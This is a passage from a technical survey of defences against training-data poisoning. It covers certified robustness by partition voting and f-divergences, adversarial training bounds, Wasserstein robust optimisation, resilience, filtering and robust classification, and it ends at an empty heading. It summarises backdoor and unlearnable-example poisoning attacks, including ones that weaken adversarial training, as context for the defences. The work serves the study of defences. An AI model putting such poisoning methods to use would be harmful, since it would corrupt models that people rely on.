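If contamination can change only a limited number of records, an ensemble can bound its effect without analyzing the training path. Deep Partition Aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi, divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. If each record's position in the dataset determines its part, a changed record affects only one model. At worst, it moves one vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. For example, if 1,800 of 3,000 models vote for one digit and 700 for the runner-up, the lead is 1,100, so up to 549 changed records cannot alter the result. If a record's part depends on its contents, one replacement can affect two parts, so the guarantee covers about half as many changes.

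The argument holds for any deterministic learner, however irregular its loss. On MNIST with flipped labels, Sosnin and colleagues report that partition voting gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training in every case they tested. Partition voting used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds. With 60,000 records, each model sees only 20, which lowers accuracy, perhaps too much for harder tasks. The method also gives no guarantee against displacement, because if every record may move slightly, every part can be contaminated and all 3,000 votes could change.

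*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) presents a framework that trains each model on a random sample of the records, with random noise added to features and optionally to labels. Its threat model sets four separate limits: how many training records may change, how far their features may move, how much their labels may change and how far the test input may move.

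Contamination changes the distribution of these noisy bags. An *f-divergence* measures such a change through the ratio of two densities:

D_f(ν′, ν) = E_ν[f(dν′/dν)], where f is convex and f(1) = 0.

Choosing f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives the total variation distance. If this distance between the two distributions of bags is at most τ, the winning class can lose at most a share τ of the votes and the runner-up can gain at most τ, so the prediction cannot change if the lead is more than 2τ. Rose and Oprea also use other choices of f that can certify more from the same vote shares.

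Suppose a bag holds 100 records drawn with replacement from data in which 0.5% may have changed. The number s of changed records in the bag follows a binomial distribution. If each changed record has moved by at most w in Euclidean distance and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the total variation distance between the clean and contaminated bags after adding noise is at most 2Φ(w√s/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Averaging this bound over s gives τ.

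Without noise, any changed record counts in full, τ is 0.39, and the winning class needs a lead of 79 percentage points. With σ = w, τ falls to 0.16 and a lead of 33 points is enough. Sampling provides most of the protection when few records have changed. For a W_∞ ball, every record in the bag may have moved, so s is always 100 and sampling provides no protection. To certify the same lead of 33 points, the noise would have to be about 24 times w.

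Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR10 to estimate the vote shares with an error probability of 0.001. They tested backdoor attacks on the digits 1 and 7, in which the attacker could alter training and test images by a distance of up to 1. With 2% of the training records changed, the ensemble kept a certified accuracy of more than 45%, whereas an earlier method that adds noise to the full dataset certified nothing useful beyond 0.5%. This is an improvement, but a classifier that always answers with the same digit would be right about half the time, regardless of contamination.

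The benefit of limiting the size of each change also shrinks quickly as the limit grows. On the full MNIST data, the ensemble tolerated substantially more changed records when training images could move by at most 1 than when they could move without limit. At a limit of 2, almost all of that advantage was gone. Adding noise to the labels improved the guarantees only on tasks with two classes. Rose and Oprea say they do not yet understand well how to balance sampling against noise.

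### Guarantees at the scale of current models

None of these experiments certifies a large language model trained from scratch. *Abstract Gradient Training* comes closest, with a classifier that has one hidden layer of 100 units and classifies 40,000 film reviews from numerical summaries produced by the language model GPT-2. The guarantees cover contamination of the reviews used to train the classifier and assume that GPT-2 itself is unaffected. Training a large model takes many thousands of steps, far more than the number for which interval bounds stayed useful in these tests, and exact certification has so far been limited to linear models.

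Voting has no such limit on model size, but training thousands of large models is unaffordable, and dividing the data among them would leave each with a small fraction of the text. The certificates are also for choices among fixed classes, while a language model produces open-ended text. Experiments that deliberately poison language models, described in a later section, can show that an attack works but cannot rule out a worse one.

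For now, the practical option is often to certify only the last layer. Fitting a linear layer to the outputs of a frozen pretrained network, with a convex loss and a ridge penalty, makes the training problem strongly convex again, so the theorem for regularised learners applies. The frozen layers must be trained on data the analyst trusts. They can also magnify displacement. If they stretch distances by a factor of up to 50, moving an input by 0.01 can move its features by 0.5, and the bound has to use the larger number. In the retinal experiment, Sosnin and colleagues therefore pretrained the frozen layers to respond little to small changes in the image.

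## Bounding error on clean data by adversarial training

One guarantee for neural networks bounds the trained classifier's error on clean data, rather than the difference between its predictions and those of a model trained on clean data. It requires no analysis of the training run and no stability constant, so it holds for non-convex losses and any training method.

### The theorem and its proof

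Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, study contamination that changes inputs but leaves every label correct. They set the label price κ to infinity, so every coupling within the radius pairs records with equal labels. Write R(f, P) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)] for the *risk*, the average loss of a classifier f on clean data. The *adversarial risk* on observed data replaces each record's loss with the largest loss at any input within distance w:

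R_adv(f, P̃; w) = E_P̃[max over ‖x′ − X̃‖ ≤ w of ℓ(f(x′), Ỹ)].

If W_∞(P, P̃) ≤ w, then for every classifier f

R(f, P) ≤ R_adv(f, P̃; w).

The proof uses a coupling that pairs each clean record (X, Y) with an observed record (X̃, Y) at most w away. X is then one of the points x′ over which the maximum is taken, so the loss at X is at most that maximum. Averaging over the coupling gives the inequality.

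Tao and colleagues prove the bound using the worst distribution in a W_∞ ball. Because the distance is symmetric, P lies in the ball of radius w around P̃, so its risk is at most the largest risk in the ball. This largest risk equals the adversarial risk. The coupling argument shows that it can't exceed the adversarial risk, and moving every observed input to its worst point within w gives a distribution in the ball that attains it.

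The match with pointwise worst-case loss holds only for W_∞, because a W_2 limit lets an adversary move some records farther than the radius. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) train against such an adversary, which leaves images that the network already misclassifies in place so that it can move others farther. The worst move for one image then depends on all the others, so the method has to estimate a quantity for the whole training set during training. Under W_∞, the learner can find each record's worst point separately.

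The proof also works when labels shift, if the maximum is taken over the possible labels too. In the running example, suppose the observed labels are 0.9x and w = 0.1. A slope θ then has a worst-case loss of ½(|0.9 − θ| + 0.1)². Its minimum is 0.005, at θ = 0.9. The clean loss at that slope is also 0.005, so the bound is exact. If 1% of the labels shift by 50, the radius has to be 50, and the bound is at least 1,250 for every slope.

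### From the theorem to a guarantee

Since the inequality holds for every classifier, a learner can look for the classifier with the smallest adversarial risk. This is *adversarial training*, which researchers developed against evasion. The learner takes the min–max approach even though the contamination has already happened, because it doesn't know which distribution in the ball is clean and so must prepare for all of them.

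A second inequality shows when this must succeed. Every point within w of an observed input is within 2w of the clean input it came from. If f̂ minimises the adversarial risk on P̃, then

R(f̂, P) ≤ min over f of R_adv(f, P; 2w).

Adversarial training therefore works against any displacement of up to w if some classifier could accurately classify the clean data even when every input may move by up to 2w. If no such classifier exists, the bound may be too large to be useful.

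Computing the theorem's bound requires an upper limit on each record's maximum loss. Tao and colleagues search for the maximum with *projected gradient descent*, which takes seven small steps in directions that raise the loss. This search can miss the worst point, so the loss it finds may be too low for a guarantee. They suggest replacing the search with certified training methods, which compute an upper limit.

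Sampling error is the other difficulty, because a network can have a low adversarial risk on its training records and a high one on new records. An analyst can address this by setting aside some observed records, say 10,000, provided the contamination of the training set did not depend on them. The analyst counts a held-out record as an error unless a certificate shows that the network correctly classifies every input within w of it. With 95% confidence, the network's error rate on clean data is at most the share of held-out records counted as errors plus 1.2 percentage points.

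Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find that robustness on test data starts to decline partway through worst-case training. They enlarge the set of distributions to allow for sampling error and prove that the training objective then bounds the true loss with high probability. The allowance has to grow with the number of small balls needed to cover the data space. They argue that this number is manageable because images have a low intrinsic dimension, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But covering a 26-dimensional cube of side 1 with maximum-norm balls of radius 0.1 takes 5^26 balls, more than 10^18. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the theorem can motivate the method but can't certify a network trained on this dataset.

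### How a small displacement can ruin a classifier

An ordinary learner can fail badly even when W_∞ is small. Tao and colleagues show this with two equally likely classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature with mean y and d weak features with mean 0.01y, and every feature has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The best classifier weights each feature by its mean when y = 1 and predicts the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is Φ(√(1 + 0.0001d)), with Φ as before. A single weak feature barely helps, but 40,000 of them raise the accuracy from 84.1% to 98.7%.

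Now let contamination shift every weak feature by −0.02y, so that its mean becomes −0.01y. In the maximum norm this is a displacement of 0.02, a fiftieth of the noise. The best classifier for the contaminated data gives the weak features negative weights, and its accuracy on clean data is

Φ((1 − 0.0001d)/√(1 + 0.0001d)).

At d = 10,000 this is 50%, no better than guessing, and at d = 40,000 it is 9.0%. More training data would not help, because this classifier is already optimal for the distribution it learned from.

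Contamination in the opposite direction raises the weak means to 0.03y. The learner then relies too heavily on the weak features, which does much less harm. The table shows accuracy on clean data in both cases.

| Training data | Training method | d = 10,000 | d = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary | 92.1% | 98.7% |
| Weak features flipped | Ordinary | 50.0% | 9.0% |
| Weak features flipped | Adversarial, radius 0.02 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
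| Weak features strengthened | Ordinary | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Weak features strengthened | Adversarial, radius 0.02 | 92.1% | 98.7% |

For linear classifiers in this model, adversarial training with radius r moves each feature's mean toward zero by r, stopping at zero, and uses the results as weights. A flipped weak feature has a mean of size 0.01, so its weight becomes zero and the classifier relies on the strong feature alone. If the weak feature is strengthened instead, its mean goes from 0.03 back to 0.01, which almost restores the clean weights.

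On the flipped data, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of 83.6%. No learner could guarantee more, because the observed data don't determine which way the contamination went. The same data could have come from a clean distribution in which the strong feature has mean 0.98y and the weak features carry no information, and the best possible accuracy on that distribution is 83.6%.

### How the norm changes the classifier

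In the Euclidean norm, the flip at d = 40,000 is a displacement of 0.02 × √40,000 = 4. The centres of the two classes are 4.47 apart, so the contamination is large by this measure.

Adversarial training with a Euclidean ball also produces a different classifier from training with the maximum norm. Moving an input by a Euclidean distance r can change the score of any linear classifier, divided by the length of its weight vector, by up to r. This penalises all linear classifiers equally, so for radii below 2.24 the learner picks the same one as in ordinary training and classifies 9.0% of clean inputs correctly. At radius 4, which is large enough to cover the contamination, the smallest worst-case error is 50%, which always predicting the same class achieves. The maximum norm works better here because it penalises classifiers that spread their weight over many features.

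Tao and colleagues found a similar effect in images that place a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The digit always matches the class in training, so a network can ignore the photograph. When they randomised the digits at test time, ordinary networks scored about 49%. Adversarial training that let every pixel change by up to 0.3 did little better, scoring 49% to 52%. When adversarial training instead let the digit change completely and kept the photograph fixed, accuracy rose to between 89% and 91%. The radius of the perturbation ball matters less than whether the ball allows changes where the misleading signal is.

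### Experiments on contaminated images

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Tao and colleagues changed the training images slightly, kept the correct labels, and measured accuracy on 10,000 unchanged test images. Some changes made each image look more like another class to a trained network, some made it look more like its own class, and some added the same faint pattern to every image of a class. In the table, no pixel changed by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, and adversarial training used the same limit.

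| Training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Each image moved towards another class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Each image moved towards its own class | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| One pattern per class, resembling another class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| One pattern per class, resembling the same class | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
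| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |
| Changes from an earlier method by Feng and colleagues | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |

A random pattern for each class was enough to reduce an ordinary network to chance accuracy, apparently because the network learned the patterns instead of the objects. Random noise of the same size gave little protection. This fits the theorem, because the bound concerns the worst point in each ball, and random noise rarely comes close to that point.

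Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 9.4 percentage points. A variant that trains on milder perturbations lowered it by 7.2 points and scored between 84% and 89% on the contaminated sets. All these results come from single runs, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little. The tests also covered only six kinds of contamination, and a different displacement of the same size might lower accuracy more.

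Results on the other datasets were similar. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, contamination could move each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. Adding clean images to the training set improved both ordinary and adversarial training, and Tao and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with added clean images. On an ImageNet subset of bulbuls and jellyfish, where contamination could change each pixel by up to 0.1, adversarial training raised accuracy for every kind of contamination. The test set for this subset has only 100 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

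### When the assumed radius is wrong

If the assumed radius r is smaller than the true displacement w, the adversarial risk may no longer bound the clean error. On the flipped Gaussian data with d = 40,000, a classifier trained with a radius of 0.005 has an adversarial error of 7.9% at that radius but misclassifies 76% of clean inputs. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of movement in the input, adding L·(w − r) to the adversarial risk makes the bound valid again. The error rate has no such L, because an arbitrarily small change in the input can flip a prediction.

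If the radius is too large, the bound still holds but is looser, and training may discard useful features. On uncontaminated Gaussian data with d = 40,000, training with a radius of 0.02 discards every weak feature and lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 84.1%.

For a particular kind of contamination, the best training radius can be smaller than the displacement. When Tao and colleagues moved CIFAR-10 images by up to 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, the best radius was about 0.4 for patterns resembling a class, 0.25 for changes computed image by image, and 0.1 for random patterns. But they needed clean test images to find these values. Someone who has only contaminated data and doesn't know how it was altered has to set the radius to the full displacement to keep the guarantee.

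A user who also wants protection against evasion needs a larger training radius. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) shows that contamination can make adversarially trained networks less robust at test time, and suggests a training radius of up to twice the contamination radius w. The ball argument explains the factor of two, since a test input may lie w from a clean input, which may itself lie w from an observed one.

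Contamination aimed at adversarial training has also made the defence less reliable. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that adversarial training worked against every attack then known that lowers a deep network's overall accuracy, although it required a lot of computation and severely reduced accuracy on natural images. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) describes later methods that succeed only when the training radius is less than half the contamination radius, where the theorem gives no guarantee. It also mentions a method that makes adversarial training itself less effective. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its altered images still left accuracy far below that of ordinary training on the originals, though part of this gap arises because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy.

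This is consistent with the theorem, because contamination can make the adversarial risk on the observed data high for every classifier, and the bound then allows a high clean error. An analyst can detect this case without clean data, because the adversarial risk on held-out observed records will also be high.

### Worst-case training over other Wasserstein balls

For W_p balls with finite p, the worst-case loss is usually too hard to compute exactly. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations*, approximate it for a small radius α by

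average loss + α·(average of ‖∇ℓ‖^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the data point, so the second term penalises models whose loss changes quickly when a data point moves. If this gradient is Lipschitz and p is above 2, the approximation error is of order α². As p grows, q approaches 1 and the penalty approaches α times the average norm of the gradient, which is also the first-order effect of a W_∞ ball.

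Kwon and colleagues also allow each training record to have moved by up to β, as in the displacement model. The penalised objective on the displaced records then approximates the worst-case loss around the original ones, with an additional error of order β. This error is negligible if β is at most of order α², so a training radius of 0.1 allows displacements of order 0.01. The theorem assumes that α and β shrink to zero as the sample grows, and its constants are unspecified, so it gives a rate but no numerical guarantee. Their main motivation was data augmentation, in which the learner displaces records on purpose, for example by blending pairs of images.

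Their experiments contaminate the test images instead of the training images. When 1% of the test pixels were turned black or white, an ordinary network trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 84.1% accuracy and the penalised one reached 87.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 51.9% and 62.1%. The penalty lowered accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point on both datasets. These results support using the method against shift at deployment, but they do not show how well it handles contaminated training data.

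*Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* applies worst-case training to mixture contamination with a W_1 ball. If the loss of a model with parameters θ changes by at most L(θ) per unit of movement in a record, the coupling argument from the introduction gives

clean risk ≤ average observed loss + ρ·L(θ).

The radius ρ is ε·W_1(P, Q) plus an allowance for sampling error. Like the theorem for W_∞, the bound holds for every θ and needs no curvature assumption. The learner minimises the right-hand side of the bound, so L(θ) acts as a regulariser. For linear models, L(θ) grows with the size of the weights.

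To set ρ, the analyst has to know how far the contaminant Q is from the clean data. The sampling allowance also shrinks slowly: for records with 12 coordinates, halving it takes about 4,096 times as many records. The bound can also be loose. In the running example, if 1% of the labels shift by 50 and the learner uses absolute error, the slope of 0.8 has a clean error of zero, but its bound is 1 (0.5 for the observed error plus 0.5 for the radius). That is higher than the clean error of always predicting zero, which is 0.8. The published penalty for linear regression also needs a correction, because it includes the slope of the loss in the inputs but not in the label. With absolute error and Euclidean distance, L(θ) should be √(‖θ‖² + 1), where the paper has ‖θ‖.

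The experiments fit regression models to wine ratings, Boston house prices and census incomes after replacing features with random values or changing labels. With enough contamination, the regularised models had lower test error than the unregularised ones, but on the wine data the regularised models did worse when there was no contamination. The experiments tried a range of penalty strengths instead of calculating a radius from the theorem, so they support regularisation but don't test the bound.

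## Limiting the effect of replaced points

The Wasserstein radius needed to cover a few arbitrary records grows with their distance from the clean data, and the bounds in the previous sections grow with the radius. The theory for mixture contamination models allows the bad records to lie at any distance. For a contaminated fraction ε, it gives the smallest error that any learner could guarantee, and it identifies learners whose guaranteed error is close to that minimum.

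### The error no method can avoid

Suppose contamination can turn two different clean distributions, P₁ and P₂, into the same observed distribution. A learner that sees only the observed data gives the same answer in both cases. If the correct answers are a distance D apart, its answer is at least D/2 away from one of them. More data can't help, because even a learner that knows the observed distribution exactly can't determine whether the clean distribution was P₁ or P₂.

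Under Huber's mixture model, this requires contaminants Q₁ and Q₂ with

(1−ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1−ε)P₂ + εQ₂.

Wherever P₂ has more mass than P₁, Q₁ has to supply the difference, and Q₂ has to do the same wherever P₁ has more. Each set of differences adds up to (1−ε)·TV(P₁, P₂), so suitable contaminants exist exactly when this is at most ε. An adversary who can also delete records is less restricted and can make any two distributions with TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ 2ε indistinguishable by changing both to their average, which is half as far from each as they are from each other.

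Take normal data with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. Two such distributions with means δ apart have total variation distance 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, with Φ as before. Solving for the largest δ that a mixture can hide gives the floor

δ/2 = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))),

which is 0.0127 for ε = 0.01 and 0.14 for ε = 0.1. Apart from sampling error, the median attains this floor exactly. Its worst case is a contaminant far to one side. The observed median is then the distance t from the clean mean at which (1−ε)Φ(t) = ½, and solving for t gives the same formula. The sample mean, by contrast, has no finite bound, because a contaminant at distance q moves it by εq.

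*Minimum distance estimation* comes close to the lowest possible error in many other problems. The analyst lists the distributions that the clean data might plausibly have, picks one within total variation distance ε of the observed distribution, and reports its mean or whatever else is of interest. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2024) restates a 1988 result by Donoho and Liu that bounds the error. The true clean distribution is also within ε of the observed one, so it is within 2ε of the one picked. The error is therefore at most the largest difference in answers between two plausible distributions within 2ε of each other. An adversary who can delete and add records can force an error of at least half that bound, so with an unlimited sample the method's error is at most twice the best possible.

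### How much the clean distribution's tails matter

If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most σ², the smallest error that any estimator of the mean can guarantee is much larger than for normal data. Suppose that σ = 1, and that 99% of the observed records are 0 and 1% are 10. If all the records are genuine, which is possible because their variance is 0.99, the true mean is 0.1. If the clean data are all 0 and the tens are contamination, the true mean is 0. The observed data are the same in both cases, so no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.05. In general, placing a fraction ε of the records at distance σ/√ε from the rest gives a lower bound of σ√ε/2, so reducing contamination by a factor of 100 reduces this bound only by a factor of 10.

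A distribution whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's cannot have 1% of its mass ten standard deviations from the mean. A fraction ε of the mass can lie at most roughly σ√(2 ln(1/ε)) from the mean, where σ is the standard deviation. It can therefore shift the mean by only about εσ√(2 ln(1/ε)), which is nearly proportional to ε.

Both rates follow from one property of the clean distribution, resilience, which *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) develops into a general theory. A distribution is *resilient* if deleting any fraction ε of its mass moves its mean by at most some small amount s(ε). If two resilient distributions are within total variation distance ε of each other, deleting at most ε of the mass of either one leaves the mass they share. Rescaled to total 1, this shared mass has a mean within s(ε) of both original means,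 so those means are at most 2s(ε) apart. Minimum distance estimation compares distributions up to 2ε apart, so its error is at most 2s(2ε).

To find s(ε) under bounded variance, suppose the deleted mass has a mean at distance D from the overall mean. The variance is then at least εD²/(1−ε), so D is at most σ√((1−ε)/ε). Deleting that mass moves the mean by εD/(1−ε), which is at most σ√(ε/(1−ε)). For a normal distribution, the worst deletion removes one tail.

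| Fraction deleted | Largest shift of the mean, variance at most 1 | Largest shift, standard normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 0.0034 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.027 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.20 |

With 1% contamination and variance at most 1, the guaranteed error bound 2s(2ε) is 0.29. No method can guarantee an error below 0.07 against an adversary who can delete and add records, so this bound is at most about four times the best possible.

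These bounds don't depend on the number of coordinates, because the mean shifts in a single direction and only the variance in that direction limits the shift. Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives an error that can grow with the number of coordinates. For a standard normal distribution, a contaminant far out in every coordinate moves each median by 0.0127, so the combined Euclidean error with 10,000 coordinates is 1.27.

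The total variation distance between a continuous distribution and any finite sample from it is 1, so Zhu and colleagues use a weaker distance, which compares only the probabilities of falling beyond a threshold along a line. For m coordinates and n records, its sampling error is of order √(m/n). The bound on the mean still holds. If two distributions on a line differ by at most ε in every such probability, deleting the top ε of the one with the higher mean and the bottom ε of the other makes their means meet or cross. Each deletion moves a mean by at most s(ε), so the original means were at most 2s(ε) apart.

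Zhu and colleagues extend resilience to other learning problems with two conditions. The best parameters for the full clean distribution must still do well after a fraction ε of it is deleted, and any parameters that do well on what remains must also do well on the full distribution. In linear regression, the second condition can fail when a feature matters for only a few records. If a feature equals 10 for 1% of records and 0 for the rest, deleting that 1% removes all information about the feature's coefficient. Their regression theorem excludes such features by limiting the fourth moment of the inputs in every direction to a constant times the square of the second moment.

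### Bounded influence, clipping and trimming

The *influence* of a record is the rate at which a small amount of contamination at that point changes the estimate. For the mean, it equals the record's distance from the mean, so it has no limit. For the median of a standard normal distribution, it is at most about 1.25, so contamination of 0.01 shifts the median by at most about 1.25 × 0.01 = 0.0125, close to the exact shift of 0.0127 found above.

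In the running example, a label y at x = 1 has an influence of (y − 0.8)/1.5 on the slope. Shifting 1% of the labels by 50 therefore moves the slope by 0.333. *Clipping* the labels to the interval from −1 to 1 before training limits how much each label can change the slope. The worst replacement then turns a label of 0.8 into −1, a change of 1.8. With 1% of the labels replaced, the average of xy changes by at most 0.018 and the slope by at most 0.018/1.5 = 0.012, whatever the replacement labels were before clipping.

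The calculation assumes the analyst knows, from a source other than the contaminated data, that clean labels lie in [−1, 1]. If the interval is too narrow, clipping also distorts the clean labels. Clipping to [−0.5, 0.5] lowers the clean slope from 0.533 to 0.333, a drop more than half as large as the change the attack caused without clipping.

*Trimming* removes the records with the largest errors and fits the model to the rest. The table compares it with clipping and with the Huber loss used earlier. Labels are shifted by 50 in whichever direction harms the method more.

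| Method | Change in slope, 1% of labels shifted | 2% shifted | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss alone | 0.333 | 0.667 | Nothing |
| Labels clipped to [−1, 1] | 0.012 | 0.024 | The range of clean labels |
| Huber loss | 0.009 | 0.017 | The usual size of clean errors |
| Worst 1% of records trimmed | 0 | 0.337 | An upper limit on ε |

Trimming recovers the exact clean slope when it removes every bad record, but it fails abruptly if there are more bad records than expected. With clipping or the Huber loss, the estimate gets worse gradually as the number of bad records grows. Trimming too much also introduces error by removing good records. If the 1% of tens in the earlier example are genuine, trimming them moves the estimated mean from 0.1 to 0.

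The calculations in the table all assume that the inputs are uncorrupted. Suppose that 1% of the records have x = 1000 and y = 1. The label is within the permitted range, but with squared loss the slope falls from 0.533 to about 0.001. The Huber loss gives almost the same result, because its gradient is the limited error multiplied by the input, which is huge. Clipping the inputs to [−1, 1] as well solves the problem here, but again relies on a known range.

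### Filtering records in many dimensions

When records have many coordinates, bad records can shift the mean without being extreme in any single coordinate, but they also increase the variance in the direction of the shift. If a fraction ε of the records is bad and their mean is at distance D from the clean mean, they shift the overall mean by εD and add at least ε(1−ε)D² to the variance in that direction. For ε = 0.01, a shift of 0.5 requires D = 50 and adds about 25 to the variance.

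*Spectral filtering* uses this relationship:

1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data could have, stop and use the remaining records.
3. Otherwise, remove records that lie far out in that direction and return to step 1.

If the contaminants add no more than σ² to the variance in any direction, they move the mean by at most σ√(ε/(1−ε)), which matches the best possible rate. Spectral filtering requires a known bound on the clean variance, and it works poorly when clean data vary far more in some directions than in others. In tests on molecules described by 300 numbers, with roughly 3% to 12% outliers, *Wasserstein Filtering* reports that spectral filtering failed completely because variation in the clean data dominated the leading direction.

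The alternative proposed there chooses records by their effect on the whole distribution. Given ε, it looks for the subset of (1−ε)n records whose distribution is farthest in W_1 from that of all n records. Removing a distant cluster changes the distribution more than removing typical records does, so the search tends to discard the cluster. Finding the best subset exactly is NP-hard, so the practical versions give each record a weight, adjust the weights by gradient steps, and drop the records with the smallest weights. A simpler version scores each record by how much its removal alone changes the distribution, but it misses clusters because removing one member leaves the others in place.

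For clean data with m coordinates and variance at most σ² in every direction, the theorem gives an error of order σ√(mε) in W_1, plus sampling error. It requires that bad records close to the clean data can be treated as slightly displaced clean records. It also requires that some subset without distant outliers be farther from the full data than any subset that includes one, which comes close to assuming that the method works. In the finite-sample example meant to show that the condition can hold, the clean data fill a cube with side length 1, and the outliers must lie at a distance of order n√m, where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records and 10 coordinates, this distance is of order 30,000.

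The experiments support the method for sizeable groups of outliers, even ones surrounded by clean data. In one test, 15% of the points sat between two rings of clean points. The best version of the filter ranked a random outlier as more suspicious than a random clean point 99% of the time, compared with 38% for spectral filtering. Across 14 standard tabular datasets, however, the filter's two main versions averaged 77% and 76%, slightly below the 79% for an existing method that looks for isolated points. When only 0.03% of about 95,000 records were outliers, those two versions scored 77% and 58%, compared with 93% for the existing method.

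The filter also cleaned a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits used to train an image generator. When 15% of the images had a quarter of their area masked, filtering improved the generator's score from 21.1 to 4.8 (lower is better). A generator trained on fully clean images scored worse, at 12.5. When 5% of the images were masked, one version of the filter detected them almost perfectly, but the generator trained on the remaining images scored 20.8. Scores ranged from 4.8 to 20.8 across training sets that were all essentially clean, which suggests that much of the variation came from the training runs and not from the contamination.

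### Down-weighting large errors in neural networks

A network can also reduce the weight of suspicious records while it trains. Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, replace squared loss with one derived from a family of distances between probability densities. If clean errors are normal with standard deviation σ, a record with error r has weight

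exp(−βr²/(2σ²)).

Setting β = 0 gives ordinary least squares. At β = 0.5, an error of σ has weight 0.78 and an error of 5σ has weight 0.002. A record's influence on the fit is its error r times its weight. This influence peaks at r = σ/√β and then falls towards zero, whereas with the Huber loss it stays at its maximum for large errors. Training alternates between updating the network and re-estimating σ.

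Ghosh and Jana prove that a changed label has bounded influence for every positive β, including in networks with ReLU units. Under least squares with normal errors, its influence is unbounded. They also prove a *breakdown point* of 50% for β between 0 and 1, meaning that contaminating less than half the data cannot move the fit arbitrarily far. No method can do better in general, because a contaminant that makes up more than half the data could be mistaken for the clean distribution. Convex losses such as absolute error have a breakdown point of zero when inputs can be extreme, as the record at x = 1000 illustrates.

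These results describe the exact minimiser of the loss when clean errors follow the assumed distribution. The proof about training shows only that the loss never rises and that, if the parameters converge, they converge to a stationary point, which may be a poor local minimum that fits the outliers. The guarantee therefore doesn't certify a particular trained network the way interval methods can. Down-weighting also wastes some clean data. Estimating the mean of normal data with β = 0.5 takes about 19% more records than using the sample mean for the same accuracy, and β = 1 takes about 54% more.

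### Classification at the lowest possible error

No method can guarantee a classifier an error below η, the contaminated fraction of the training data. The algorithm in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) achieves an error of η + ε on clean data, where ε can be made arbitrarily small. Earlier efficient methods guaranteed 2η + ε or worse.

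The factor of two arises because the best-fitting classifier can make more errors on the clean data than on the observed data. The true classifier disagrees with at most a fraction η of the observed records, so the best-fitting one does too. But its errors may all fall on clean records that the attacker left in place, and it may also misclassify every clean record that the attacker removed, which adds up to another fraction η.

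On some problems, no fixed rule can avoid this error. Suppose 2% of loan applicants have identical features and the same correct label, and an attacker can change 1% of all records. The attacker can flip the label for half of these applicants, so that the data look the same whichever label is correct. A fixed rule gives them all one label, so in one of the two cases it misclassifies 2% of applicants. A classifier that picks each of their labels at random with equal probability misclassifies 1% of applicants on average in either case.

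Blanc, whose method Klivans and colleagues build on, found the general principle behind the coin. For each candidate classifier, the learner can estimate how much contamination would have been needed to produce the observed data if that candidate were correct. It then looks for a randomised classifier that disagrees with each candidate by no more than that amount. If the labels of the identical applicants split 75 to 25, for example, the learner gives the majority label with probability 0.75. It errs on 0.5% of all applicants if the majority label is correct, and on 1.5% if it is not. The attacker would have had to change exactly these fractions in the two cases, so the learner doesn't need to know η.

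Blanc's search was too slow to run. Klivans and colleagues replace it with repeated voting. In each round, the algorithm takes a weighted vote of the candidate classifiers, then raises the weight of each candidate that disagreed with the vote more than contamination could explain. The final classifier uses the vote from a randomly chosen round. Because the true classifier is one of the candidates, the votes on average cannot disagree with it by much more than η.

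The result assumes that some classifier in the chosen class labels all clean data correctly, and that the learner has a separate, uncontaminated sample of unlabeled inputs. The version for general classes also needs a subroutine that finds the best-fitting classifier, which is NP-hard in the worst case even for linear classifiers. This version's sample size grows as 1/ε⁴. With ε = 0.01 and a class of VC dimension 10 (a measure of how flexible the class is), the formula gives more than five billion records before applying its unspecified constant. For a linear classifier on normal inputs with m coordinates, another version avoids the subroutine, but its running time is m raised to a power that grows roughly as 1/ε². The theorem shows what efficient algorithms can achieve in principle, but the data and running time required rule out most practical use for now.

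### When bad records look normal

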